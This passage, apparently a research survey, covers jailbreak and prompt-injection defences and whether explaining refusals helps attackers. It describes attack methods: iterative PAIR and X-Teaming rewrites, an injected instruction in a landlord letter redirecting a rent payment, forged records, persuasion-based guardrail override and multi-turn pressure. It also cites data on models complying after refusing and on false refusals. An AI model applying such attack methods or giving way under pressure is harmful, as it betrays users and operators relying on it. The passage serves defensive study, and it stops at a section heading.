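Most of these models were never trained to reason about written safety rules, as models are in deliberative alignment. The distilled DeepSeek models learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, with no documented safety training of their own, and may have learned to write what looks like deliberation without it having much effect on their answers. These models' failures are therefore poor evidence against deliberative alignment.

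GPT-OSS-20B is the important exception. Yamaguchi and colleagues and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) both describe it as a product of deliberative alignment. It gives defenders their best evidence. Its uncertain decisions formed gradually, and it was the only one of Ri and colleagues' four models that complied with fewer harmful requests with reasoning than without. It had the fewest swings per trace, but about 28% of them had a significant effect, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B.

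Still, the first-token probe worked well on GPT-OSS-20B too, with an AUROC of 0.94 on harmful and harmless requests together. Thinking also raised its false refusal rate to 45% on these deliberately difficult harmless requests, the highest of the four models. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the distilled models and differs from them in many other ways, so we can't be confident that deliberative alignment explains its more gradual decisions.

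Defenders could also accept that the decision comes early and argue that the training produced it. A model that has practised applying safety rules thousands of times might recognise a forbidden request at once. Reasoning would then be useful in training even if the model barely needed it later. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't a fault when the request is clear. But they found no sign that models reliably learn this kind of recognition, since training on safety reasoning mostly shifted the balance between attack success and false refusals.

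The case for reasoning is stronger when a request's harm isn't obvious at the start. When Fu and colleagues split harmful requests into pieces and hid them across a long text, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely much more often at higher reasoning effort. A model has to put such a request together before it can judge it, so it has more to work out than with a self-contained jailbreak. Ri and colleagues didn't test such requests.

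These studies also tested only open models of moderate size. Outside researchers can't repeat most of the experiments on the leading closed models because the companies don't release their models' unaltered reasoning, as *Beyond a Single Direction* notes.

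## Does explaining a refusal help an attacker who tries again?

Companies can hide a model's private reasoning, but an attacker can read the refusal and use it to plan another attempt. In the most direct test, on a guardrail for AI agents, explaining each rejection raised such an attacker's success rate from 30% to 39% and barely helped honest users. Most of that increase disappeared after the guardrail was trained against an attacker who read its messages, and honest users then completed more of their tasks.

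### What a reply gives away

Security engineers have long worried about informative error messages. A thief who sees "wrong password" on a login page learns that the username exists, which "wrong username or password" would not reveal. Man and colleagues cite a precedent from cryptography that Serge Vaudenay published in 2002. Some servers responded differently to badly padded messages than to other faulty messages, and an attacker could use that difference to decrypt other people's data.

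The same argument applies to refusals. Let $B$ stand for what an attacker doesn't know about a defence, such as which of its rules an attempt would break. If $D$ is the decision to allow or reject the attempt and $M$ is the message, the attacker learns

$$I(D, M; B) = I(D; B) + I(M; B \mid D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. With a fixed message the last term is zero. If four rules are equally likely to have caused a rejection and the message names the right one, the attacker gains two bits. The first term remains whatever the message, because even a bare refusal reveals that the attempt failed.

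An attacker can also learn from things other than a refusal's wording. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) lists error messages, records of tool use, and the rough timing and length of replies. It describes "refusal shaping" as an attempt to make refusals as uninformative as possible. This is difficult because a filter that blocks a request before the model runs will usually reply sooner than one that checks the finished answer, so timing can reveal which kind is in use. Even the safety-filter errors that Li and colleagues called maximally bare show an attacker that a filter, not the model, stopped the request.

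Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate how much such information is worth. If $Z$ is everything the attacker sees in one reply, $T$ is what the attacker wants to find out and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable chance of failure, they put the number of queries needed at about

$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}.$$

An attacker who gains 0.1 bits of information per reply needs about 66 queries to reduce the chance of failing to 1%, and one who gains 0.2 bits needs about 33.

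The formula can't be a strict minimum on the number of queries in every case, though Kaneko and Baldwin present it as one. If one reply settled a yes-or-no question, it would provide one bit and a single query would be enough, but the formula requires almost seven. It makes more sense as a rule for replies that each reveal little, and their experiments on seven models fit it well. Adaptive attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. The number of queries didn't follow the formula for attackers who only paraphrased their requests, because they didn't use the extra information.

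This is a good argument for hiding a model's reasoning. It's weaker evidence against explaining refusals, because Kaneko and Baldwin didn't compare refusals with and without explanations. A sentence or two of explanation probably reveals much less than a full record of how the model interpreted the request.

### Do plain refusals already teach the attacker?

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that accurate refusals help attackers even without explanations. They tested this with PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request after each failure. The target had a filter that checked incoming requests. Over 100 samples, the share of attacks that had succeeded rose from 12% at the first step to 26%, 36%, 80% and 100% at the fifth.

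These results may overstate how much the rewriting helped. Five independent tries with a 12% chance each would succeed only 47% of the time, but Zhao and colleagues label the results "Successful PAIR Attacks". If they included only attacks that eventually worked, the last figure had to be 100% whether or not the rewriting helped. Another of their tests makes that selection more likely, since PAIR succeeded on only 0.9% of 3,817 requests to GPT-OSS-20B when a filter screened the requests for harmful intent.

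The attacker also shows little sign of steady learning. Among the attacks that hadn't yet succeeded, 12%, 16% and 14% worked at the first three steps, and 69% worked at the next. To measure what the refusals contributed, Zhao and colleagues would have needed a second attacker who rewrote requests without seeing any replies. The test also can't show whether adding a reason to a refusal helps the attacker more.

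### Three messages about one rent payment

Man and colleagues compared explanations with fixed messages. Their guardrail checks each action and reply that an agent proposes. The attacker can alter the user's messages and the agent's tool results, and reads everything the guardrail writes to the agent. The guardrail also receives the user's original request through a channel the attacker can't tamper with.

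In their example, a user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The letter raises the rent by €100, but the attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. The agent proposes a payment with the new amount and the wrong account, and the guardrail rejects it. Man and colleagues describe what could happen after each of three different rejection messages.

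| Message | What the agent does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Silent: "This request can't be completed as-is." | Gives up, so the rent stays at the old amount | Learns only that the payment failed |
| States the rule: the recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | Forges a second record |
| Refers to what the user authorised: the request covers the amount, not the recipient | Changes the amount and keeps the old recipient | Has no condition to meet with a false claim |

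These outcomes are illustrative, but Man and colleagues also ran a rent task of this kind. The agent made the correct change in none of five attempts with a fixed message, and in four of five with messages of the third type.

### What happened when the attacker read the explanations

The main comparison used 474 scenarios from FORK-World, a benchmark in which the attacker adapts to every message. Each scenario ran five times, and an attack or a user's task counted as successful if it worked in at least one run. The table gives percentages. Its last column comes from AgentDojo, an older benchmark whose attacks are fixed in advance.

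| Guardrail | Attack success, FORK-World | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attacker | Attack success, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 73.8 | 81.8 | 32.7 |
| Fixed message, no learned rules | 30.3 | 58.6 | 70.9 | 1.2 |
| Explanations, no learned rules | 39.3 | 60.1 | 71.5 | 2.7 |
| Explanations, rules learned against an attacker who reads them | 31.1 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 1.1 |
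| Explanations, rules learned against an attacker who can't read them | 39.5 | 61.9 | 78.5 | 3.2 |

Without learned rules, explanations let the attacker succeed in about 43 more scenarios, which is too many to attribute to chance. Users completed their tasks in only about seven more, which could easily be chance. Attackers gained this much even though the guardrail had general written instructions not to reveal how it detects attacks or suggest conditions an attacker could meet just by claiming to.

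On AgentDojo, where the attacker doesn't read the messages and adapt, explanations raised attack success by only 1.5 percentage points. Man and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the harm comes from the attacker reading the messages. That is plausible, but attacks on AgentDojo rarely succeed, so even this small rise more than doubled the success rate. An explanation could also help an attack that never adapts, because an agent that is already following the attacker's instructions may use the guardrail's feedback to revise the harmful action and try again. A better test would hide the messages from the FORK-World attacker but still show them to the agent.

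#### How the guardrail learned what to say

Man and colleagues improved the guardrail by having it practise against an attacker that also improved. Neither side's model weights changed. Each built up a set of rules in plain English, and the process went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 65 pairs of goals. Each pair had a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same setting, so the guardrail couldn't succeed just by blocking certain kinds of action.
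2. The attacker made five attempts in a row at each harmful goal, reading every message and keeping notes between attempts.
3. A program checked what had actually changed in the simulated environment, ignoring what the agent or attacker claimed.
4. A language model drew lessons from the results. If the attacker had exploited a message, the lesson concerned what to leave out, and if a message had helped the agent finish its task, the lesson concerned what to include.
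5. The two sides took turns updating their rules, four times each. They also played against older versions of each other, so that a fix for the newest attack wouldn't reopen an old weakness.

With these rules, explanations led to almost the same attack success as a fixed message, and users completed about 10 percentage points more of their tasks under attack. When the attacker couldn't read the messages during practice, attack success stayed at about 39%. Compared with the AgentDojo result, this is better evidence that it matters whether the attacker can read the messages.

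Each set of learned rules came from a single training run, so another run might give somewhat different figures. That doesn't affect the comparison of the two guardrails without learned rules, because neither was trained.

The learned rules also changed which actions the guardrail blocked. To isolate the effect of the messages, Man and colleagues kept the learned rules for decisions and changed only the messages, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail's model. Attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time with a fixed message and 22.1% with explanations. Users completed 60.1% of their tasks with the fixed message and 86.1% with explanations.

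In that test, explaining rejections had no measurable downside and helped users a great deal. But Man and colleagues don't report how well explanations without learned rules worked with Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model might write safer explanations without any practice.

#### Would the same happen with a chatbot's refusals?

These results come from a guardrail, not from a model's own refusals. The guardrail can compare each action with a request known to be genuine. A chatbot usually has only the messages of the person asking, who may be the attacker, so it has no independent record of what anyone authorised.

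FORK-World includes 203 other scenarios in which the user is the attacker. The trained guardrail also reduced attack success there, from 55% to 25% for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Man and colleagues don't compare fixed messages with explanations in those scenarios, so it's unclear how much an explanation would help someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot directly.

### Misleading the attacker

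Zhao and colleagues propose replacing refusals with replies that only look like successful jailbreaks. Their system, ProAct, has three steps:

1. One model checks whether the chatbot refused. If it didn't, the user gets the original answer.
2. If it did, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks harmful. It might produce a meaningless string of symbols and describe it as encoded instructions. This model sees only a short summary of the request, to keep real harmful content out of the reply.
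3. A third model judges whether the reply looks convincing and asks for changes if it doesn't.

Automated attacks usually stop when their own judge rates a reply as a success, so a misleading reply that looks like compliance can end the attack early. Zhao and colleagues tested this by running X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that uses several cooperating models, against GPT-4.1-mini with a filter on incoming requests. The attack succeeded 60 to 78% of the time against ordinary refusals and 17 to 40% of the time against misleading replies, depending on the set of requests.

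Both cases used the same filter, so this is good evidence that the reply affects an automated attacker's success. But the benefit varied a lot. For Llama-3-8B without the filter, X-Teaming's success rate on JailbreakBench fell only from 79% to 69%.

ProAct depends on the attacker trusting a judge that mistakes fake answers for real ones. Someone who tries to decode the symbols in a fake answer will soon find that they mean nothing. Since ProAct writes fakes only after a refusal, anyone who recognises one learns the same thing they would have learned from the refusal.

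*HoneyTrap* (2026) uses deception to keep the attacker busy instead. One of its prompts tells a model to make attackers believe they are close to success, using replies that are both vague and excessively detailed.

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, prepare for cases where a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals. They train the model to prefer a useless answer over a usable one, such as telling someone who wants malware to press the Ctrl key three times. If $y_u$ is the useless answer and $y_h$ the harmful one, part of the training minimises

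$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x, y_u) - s(x, y_h) - m\,]\big),$$

where $s$ is the average log-probability per token, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ is the margin by which the useless answer should win, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the training responds. Other parts of the training make both answers less likely, so the model should still prefer to refuse.

Simko and colleagues report fewer successful jailbreaks in most settings, but they warn that deliberately fooling automated judges "raises unresolved safety concerns", including possible new weaknesses. Fooling the judges also makes safety testing harder, because researchers often use the same judges as attackers, and these may count a useless answer as a successful attack. Simko and colleagues instructed a stronger judge to look for such answers, and a well-resourced attacker could do the same.

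Deception could be especially bad for honest users, because when a chatbot wrongly refuses a harmless question, ProAct replaces the refusal with nonsense that looks like a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of usefulness on a test of following ordinary instructions. But ProAct acts only after a refusal, and such instructions rarely lead to one, so the test doesn't show how ProAct affects people whose requests the model wrongly refuses.

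### Learning from the attacker's retries

A defender can also learn from repeated attempts. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, put a small model in front of the chatbot to rewrite every incoming request. They first train it to make disguised harmful requests easier to refuse and harmless ones easier to answer. Once it is in use, the system treats any request the chatbot refuses as harmful and trains the rewriter further, so that the chatbot is more likely to refuse similar requests.

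An attacker's retries are often nearly identical, so they could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues split each training update $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ that points the same way as recent updates and a part $g^{\perp}$ that doesn't. They then apply

$$g' = \lambda g^{\parallel} + g^{\perp}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01,$$

which keeps only 1% of the repeated part. Without this step, attack success on Llama 3 was about 11 points higher.

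With up to 20 tries per request, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama 3 with no defence, 61% with a rewriter that had stopped learning and 31% with one that kept learning. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 69%, 43% and 30%. Continued learning clearly helped, though the attack still succeeded on almost a third of requests.

The defence doesn't depend on hiding the reason for a refusal, so a developer could probably combine it with explanations. But it recognises refusals by looking for any of 208 stock phrases, so a model that gives only its reasons, as some of Kim and Kim's models do, might never trigger the learning.

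The defence could also make false refusals worse. Users often rephrase a harmless question after it is refused, and the system would learn from the first refusal to reject the rephrased version too. Kaneko and colleagues found that the models became slightly better at predicting good answers to harmless questions, but they didn't report how often the models wrongly refused.

### What honest users gain from an explanation

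A user who knows why a request failed can correct it or look for help elsewhere. One who gets only "I can't help with that" has to guess, and may try several rewordings, much as an attacker would. The benefit of an explanation can be large, at least when an AI agent is reading it. In Man and colleagues' results, the agent recovered and finished the user's task in 79% of the attempts that included a rejection when the guardrail explained its decisions, compared with 58% when it applied the same rules but gave a fixed message.

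Most of the evidence on people is about which replies they like. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 participants rated replies to requests while imagining either a harmless or a harmful motive. They rated direct refusals worst and explained refusals somewhat better, especially for transparency. They preferred replies that partly complied by giving only general information. These had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal, and they don't have to include a reason. Because the participants were playing a role, the study can't show whether explanations help real users get what they need.

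Some explanations may harm users. Li and colleagues found that around 40% of refusals in conversations about suicide and self-harm described the user's request or intention as wrong. They worry that this could add to the shame of someone already in distress, though they didn't study how users reacted.

### Which reasons reveal least

Reasons seem safest when attackers learn nothing new from them, or nothing they can act on. The table applies Man and colleagues' rules to several kinds of reason, with examples from the rent payment and a request for a fake doctor's note.

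| Kind of reason | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The harm in the request | The note would describe an examination that never took place | Almost nothing, since the attacker already knows this |
| The limits of what the user asked for | The request covers the amount, not the recipient | Which part failed, but no easy way around it |
| A condition that someone could claim to meet | Only a doctor can request this | A false claim to try next |
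| An internal rule or threshold | The recipient must appear in two records | A target for forged evidence |
| The method of detection | The filter flagged a particular phrase | The words to change |

Man and colleagues tested their rules as a set, so it's unclear how much each one contributes.

Some information leaks only over several replies. Suppose a company has a confidential list of approved destinations for its data. Refusing one destination reveals little, but someone who asks about enough of them can work out the whole list. One of the learned rules therefore limits the guardrail to saying that the requested destination isn't approved, without confirming or denying any others.

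An explanation can identify the problem exactly without helping the attacker succeed. In another of Man and colleagues' examples, a user asked about flights and car hire, and the attacker added a request to create a calendar event. The guardrail rejected the added request and gave as its reason that the user had asked only for travel information. The attacker then repeated the calendar request as if the user had just made it. The guardrail rejected it again because the user's real request hadn't changed. The attacker failed in all five attempts at this scenario.

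A chatbot can't check a request that way, but it can base its reasons for refusing on what the user wants to do rather than on how they phrased it. If someone hides a request for a forged note inside a story, a refusal that mentions the forgery reveals that the disguise failed, but a bare refusal would suggest much the same thing.

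## Do refusals hold over long conversations and series of actions?

Refusals hold much better when researchers place a model directly at a harmful step than when a simulated user leads it there over many turns. One model never took the harmful step when placed there directly, but failed in 37% of live exchanges with a simulated user. An earlier refusal makes some models more likely to grant a smaller request later and others less likely. Nobody seems to have tested whether the wording of the earlier refusal matters.

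### Placed at a harmful step, or led there

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the clearest comparison of the two tests. It covers 13 open-weight models, including Reflection's own Beam, all acting as agents with simulated tools.

For each scenario in the fixed test, Reflection prepared a series of actions that stopped just before a harmful one. Each model received this history, including the results of the earlier actions, and wrote the next message. A judge model then classified the message as refusing, redirecting the user or taking the harmful action. The test had ten scenarios for each of 11 kinds of harm, such as fraud and privacy violations, and each model was run on every scenario three times.

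In the live test, another language model played a malicious user. It began with a legitimate task and then worked towards a harmful goal over up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each reply. It also invented the results of the agent's actions. There were again ten scenarios for each kind of harm, and each tested model went through every scenario ten times. A separate judge graded each whole exchange three times on a scale from 1 to 10, and the tested model failed if the median grade was 5 or more. A single practical step towards the harmful goal could count as a failure, even if the model refused afterwards.

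The table gives the percentage of harmful compliance for nine of the models.

| Model | Fixed series | Live series |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Beam | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Inkling 1T | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 7.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.6 | 52.7 |

Eight of the 13 models had no failures in the fixed test, so that test can't distinguish between them. In the live test, the same eight failed between 4% and 37% of the time.

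Part of the gap may come from having more chances to fail. A model with no failures in 330 answers could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, it would fail at least once in 15 independent turns about 13% of the time, which is close to Beam's result. But GPT-OSS-120B would need a failure rate of about 4% per turn to reach 47%, more than four times its rate in the fixed test. These estimates are rough because repeated tries at one scenario aren't really independent, but extra chances alone probably don't explain the worst results.

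The live user could also spread the harm over several steps that looked harmless, and the scoring was stricter. Reflection changed all of these at once, so its results don't show how much each change mattered.

A model's refusals in ordinary conversation were a poor guide to its behaviour in the live test. Across the same 11 kinds of harm, GPT-OSS-120B refused or redirected about 85% of harmful conversational requests, compared with about 71% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, yet it failed more than ten times as often in the live test. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the model usually explained to itself why a request wasn't allowed. That habit may protect it within one answer, but evidently doesn't keep it safe over a long task.

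### How Beam learned to refuse

Beam's safety training starts with a version of deliberative alignment. Reflection adds a step in which a second model rewrites the reasoning to read as general thinking about safety instead of repeating the policy.

In conversations with several turns, Reflection trains only on the last reply. If $x_i$ is the user's message at turn $i$ and $r_i$ the model's reply, the training minimises

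$$-\log P(r_n \mid x_1, r_1, \dots, x_{n-1}, r_{n-1}, x_n).$$

The earlier replies, which can be harmful, appear only as context, so the model learns to refuse the next request even when it appears to have helped with harmful ones before. This extends the remedy for forced openings to a whole conversation.

Reinforcement learning comes next, with tasks that include multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and tool use. A judge that can see the earlier turns passes a reply to a harmful request if the model refuses or redirects, which means helping with a different goal, for example by offering safety resources. Reflection scores its conversation tests in a very similar way, and in those tests a refusal with reasons counts the same as one without. The reward therefore seems to give Beam no incentive to explain its refusals, and we can't tell from Beam's results whether explanations would have helped.

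Reinforcement learning improved the safety-trained model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but lowered its rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then combined it with a model trained for other abilities, which reversed about half of the safety gain and most of the drop in answering harmless requests. In the conversation tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. There are no live results for a version trained without the multi-turn examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed to Beam's 14.5%.

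### How often a model gives way after refusing

A low failure rate over a whole exchange could mean that the model refused once and the attacker gave up, or that it kept refusing under pressure. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether models keep refusing under pressure in *BLINDSPOT*. They tested 13 commercial and open-weight models as agents in 35 workplace scenarios, with exchanges averaging 14.7 turns.

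In one scenario, a finance analyst asks an agent to summarise a confidential report and later to send it to someone outside the company. The rules require a current approval to send it, which the analyst may claim to have. The researchers' software checks the agent's actions against the rules in force at that moment, so an agent that writes a cautious reply but sends the file anyway fails.

The post-refusal failure rate is

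$$\text{PFR} = \frac{N_{\text{refused, then failed}}}{N_{\text{refused}}},$$

where $N_{\text{refused}}$ counts the attacks that the model refused at first. The table gives this rate and the effect of repeating an attack, all in percent. The last two columns show how many combinations of a scenario and an attack produced at least one failure.

| Model | Refused at first | Of those, later failed | Failed in one run | Failed within ten runs |
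|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 27 | 23 | 51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 47 | 42 | 75 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20 | 60 | 59 | 87 |

Models that refused less often at first were also generally more likely to abandon their refusals later. GPT-4o initially refused 57% of all attacks, but it maintained its refusal in only about 42% of all attacks. For Mistral Large 3, the figure fell from 20% to 8%.

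The exact rates for the strongest models are doubtful. GPT-5.6 Sol refused and then failed in 4% of all attacks, but the main results show it failing for any reason in only 2%. The figures for three other models are inconsistent in the same way. They may come from different sets of runs, but Asif and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The large differences between strong and weak models are probably real, but differences of a few points aren't reliable.

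Repeating an attack exposed new failures in every model, but fewer than would be expected if every combination were equally likely to fail. If each combination had a 3% chance of making GPT-5.6 Sol fail, ten independent runs would break about 26% of them, but the measured figure was 11%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 93%, and the measured figure was 51%. Failures must therefore be concentrated in certain combinations, while others are hard to break by repetition alone.

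Longer exchanges were also riskier. GPT-4o failed in 5% of attacks limited to one turn, 17% of those limited to eight turns and 22% of those that ran to the end.

BLINDSPOT, unlike Reflection, included runs in which the simulated user couldn't see the agent's previous reply. Every model failed 1.6 to 4 times as often when the user could see it. The failure rate rose from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. So adapting to replies makes a large difference, apart from the number of tries. But a user who can't see the replies also can't answer a question or follow up on an offer, and some of the messages must have made little sense. We therefore can't tell from this gap how much an attacker learns from refusals in particular.

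### Asking for less after a refusal

The simulated users in these tests could try many approaches at once. Jordan studied one approach on its own, asking for less after a refusal. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique, and it modestly raises the chance that people will agree.

Each small request asked for one opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan also tried putting a large request on an unrelated topic before the small one, to test whether any refusal would have the same effect. Nine models answered 60 small requests ten times under each condition. The table shows the percentage of small requests that each of six models granted. These figures come from a repeat of the main experiment and differ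 slightly from the original results.

| Model | Asked directly | After refusing something unrelated | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 44 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 14 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46 | 33 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 35 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 0 | 1 |

An unrelated refusal clearly lowered compliance in five of the nine models and raised it in two, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. Every model complied more when the small request was a retreat from the larger one than when it followed an unrelated refusal, although the difference could be due to chance for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

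Opus 5 often gave part of the larger answer instead of refusing outright, so its result needs careful interpretation. After a full refusal, it granted the small request 42% of the time, compared with at least 97% otherwise. Even counting only full refusals, it granted the small request 27 to 34 percentage points more often than when asked directly, depending on how the average is taken.

These gains did not extend to the refusals that matter more for safety. Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, excluding plainly harmful requests. Most of the requests in the test asked for something usable, such as instructions or a message to send. No model became significantly more willing to comply after refusing a larger version of the request. When the models refused the first request, compliance fell by 16 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 for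 Gemini 3 Flash.

Jordan tentatively suggests that a model keeps to the position it took when it refused. When Opus 5 refused the opinion questions, it nearly always said that it would be guessing, and it can give a single hedged opinion without contradicting that. But a model that has refused to write a set of instructions can't write a shorter set without going back on its refusal. If this is right, the reason a model gives for refusing could affect how well the refusal holds, because the reason determines which later requests the refusal covers.

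### Would a stated reason help later or hurt?

One conjecture is that giving a reason helps a model keep refusing, because the reason stays in the conversation. If the model declines to write a fake doctor's note because it would be forgery, that reason still applies when the user rewords the request, whereas "I can't help with that" leaves no reason to check the new wording against. A narrow reason might instead weaken later refusals by implying that the request would be fine without the one objectionable detail.

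Some evidence suggests that earlier refusals can make later ones more likely. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put one or two sample refusals before a request and cut the success rate of one attack on Llama-2 from 21% to 0%. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, attacked six models over five turns and succeeded in 55% of conversations. According to Jordan, the success rate was 6.6% in conversations where the first reply was a refusal. But the requests that drew an immediate refusal were probably also the most obviously harmful, so the refusal itself may have had little effect.

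Other evidence counts against a simple anchoring effect. Jordan found that a refusal makes some models more likely to comply later. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that how often a model refused to write an argument for a wrong answer did not reliably predict how well it resisted such arguments later.

Giving a reason may instead weaken a refusal, because the user can argue with it. Models often give way to argument. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model press another for an essay against a scientific or historical consensus, such as evolution. One copy of Claude Opus 4.7 got such an essay from another within five turns in 65% of conversations. The attacker could also recast the essay as fiction, so argument doesn't explain all of these successes. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*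 (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick refused in 30% of conversations when users asked for its view directly. When users argued a position instead, refusals nearly vanished in every model.

Neither result shows that giving a reason for a refusal makes it easier to argue against. Some of the attacker's best arguments in the essay study were against refusing at all, and a user could equally make those in reply to a bare refusal. Bare refusals may also provoke more attempts. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users either escalate or stop talking to it.

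Both conjectures remain untested, because no published experiment seems to have varied the wording of a model's own refusal and then measured whether the model complied later. *Let Them Down Easy!* varied the wording but measured what people thought of it. Man and colleagues varied messages that attackers could learn from, but those messages came from a separate guardrail, not from the model under attack.

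The closest data are on refusals that end with an offer, rather than refusals that give reasons. In Jordan's study, after a model refused a larger request, a smaller one succeeded far more often if the refusal had ended with an offer that already covered it. The link disappeared after accounting for what the smaller request asked for and whether the model had really refused the larger one, so the offer may not have caused the difference. Jordan suggests inserting the same refusal into conversations with and without an offer, and the same method would work for testing the effect of giving reasons.

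Researchers could plant a bare refusal in some conversations and a reasoned one in others, with neutral text added to the bare one to match the length. In half of the conversations the user would send the same next message whatever the refusal had been, and in the other half a live attacker would read the refusal and respond. If $p$ is the share of conversations in which the model later complies, the two effects are

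$$A = p^{\text{same}}_{\text{bare}} - p^{\text{same}}_{\text{reason}}, \qquad G = \big(p^{\text{live}}_{\text{reason}} - p^{\text{live}}_{\text{bare}}\big) + A,$$

where $A$ measures anchoring and $G$ measures what the attacker gains from reading the reason, whether by arguing with it or by learning from it. Suppose the same next message succeeds 20% of the time after a bare refusal and 15% after a reasoned one, while a live attacker succeeds 30% and 32% of the time. Then $A$ is 5 points and $G$ is 7, so the reason would protect the model from a user who ignores it and slightly weaken it against one who reads it.

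## When has a defence made attacks more successful?

Some defences have made models comply with more harmful requests than they did with no defence. In the clearest case, training GPT-OSS-20B on written safety reasoning raised attack success from 27% to about 71%. The evidence for the most striking published claim, which is about AI agents, is weaker than it appears because the researchers chose the attacks after seeing which ones got past the defences. None of these experiments compared terse refusals with reasoned ones, so their results are a caution about defences in general.

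A defence backfires if attacks succeed more often with it than without it. For a model $M$, a defence $D$ and a set of attacks $A$, this means

$$\text{ASR}(M \text{ with } D, A) > \text{ASR}(M, A),$$

with the same judge and the same number of tries on both sides. The researchers also have to choose the attacks without looking at the results. A defence that stops nothing has failed but hasn't backfired, and false refusals are a separate cost. By this definition, the explained rejections in Man and colleagues' guardrail didn't backfire. They let attackers succeed more often than a fixed message did, but far less often than with no guardrail.

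### Learned shortcuts in agents

A prompt injection hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a file or a web page. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested three kinds of training meant to make models resist such instructions. StruQ uses special markers to separate trusted instructions from outside text. SecAlign uses preference training to teach the model to avoid responses that obey the injected command. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

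| Model | Extra training | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 82.7 | 0.0 |
| | StruQ | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| | SecAlign | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| | StruQ | 18.0 | 54.5 |
| | SecAlign | 6.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 79.6 | 0.6 |
| | Meta SecAlign | 68.0 | 0.2 |

In Li and Zhao's test of 289 attacks, the success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 17% to 63% with StruQ and 73% with SecAlign. They picked these attacks from a larger pool after running the models on it. They chose 160 because an original model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and the other 129 because they got past several defended models. They didn't add a matching group of attacks that only the defended models had stopped, so the increases shouldn't be taken at face value.

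Selection like this can create a large gap between two equally safe models. Suppose each refuses 70% of 1,000 attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first model will refuse about 210 attacks that the second misses, so on those 210 the first scores 100% and the second scores 0%. In the test, the SecAlign version of Llama refused about 162 fewer attacks than the original. That is almost exactly the number of attacks chosen because the original refused them and the SecAlign version did not.

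The harmless prompts have the same problem. Li and Zhao define this group as prompts that the original model answers and a defended one refuses, which guarantees the original a false refusal rate of 0%. They say the set is a stress test for finding kinds of failure, not an estimate of overall performance. It is good for that purpose, but it can't support the claim that the training made the models less secure overall.

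The scoring is also harsh on these defences, because it counts an attack as detected only if the model refuses. Some attacks put a command inside an ordinary task, such as in a text to be translated. A model that translated the command without obeying it would have handled the attack correctly, but would be scored as having missed it.

#### The fairer comparison

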